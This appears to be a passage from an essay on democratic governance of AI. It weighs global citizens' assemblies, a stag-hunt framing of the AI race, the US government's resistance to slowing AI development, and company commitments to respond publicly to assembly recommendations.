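The Global Citizens' Assembly gives some indication of how quickly a global assembly can work. In 2026 it brought together 105 people from more than 60 countries to discuss food and climate. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that they met by video twice a week for seven weeks. According to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), the organisers planned to have the assembly discuss AI later in the year.

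Seven weeks, not counting recruitment, is much shorter than the 29 months JTC 21 needed to agree on a draft of its first AI standard. But it is too long for decisions due within days, such as whether a company should release a particular model. Landemore herself wrote in August that there might not be enough time for a full global process. She instead proposed three stages, starting with a consultation through AI chatbots that could produce a draft within months. Online discussions between people would follow, and then national assemblies and a global one.

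A standing assembly could avoid some of the delay by setting limits in advance. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that an assembly define what officials may do in an emergency before one happens, and later review whether they acted legitimately. Evaluators could then apply the limits to each new model without reconvening the assembly. But members cannot set limits for dangers nobody has thought of, and AI is improving so fast that they might have to revise the limits several times a year.

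### Governments that do not want the stag

The stag hunt assumes that every participant would prefer a shared slowdown. The current US government has given little sign that it would. According to Hendrix, President Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the terms of the table above, he values the lead at more than 4. He also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, according to Austin. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reports that he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. A trustworthy witness would not change such a government's decision, because fear that China will cheat is not its only reason to race.

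Landemore answered in August that a global constitution for AI could work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose their reputation, or their place in joint safety research and chip-supply arrangements. The comparison is fair for the long run, but the declaration took decades to gain its influence, and Landemore and Tang want to affect a race that is already under way. Exclusion from chip supplies is also a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

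Public pressure could work faster if voters cared about the assembly's verdict. In the American polls, majorities already wanted AI to slow down, so the verdict might give politicians a more specific demand. The political scientist Yanina Welp argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (2026) that such panels neither restore trust nor stop populism. Most people would not have met any of the assembly's 105 members, and those who disagreed with the verdict could reasonably object that the members were unelected.

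Without waiting for either government, the companies could agree to answer each of an assembly's recommendations publicly and with reasons, as politicians in East Belgium must. This would not require them to slow down, so it would be less exposed to Trump's threat. Anthropic or OpenAI could also make this commitment alone.
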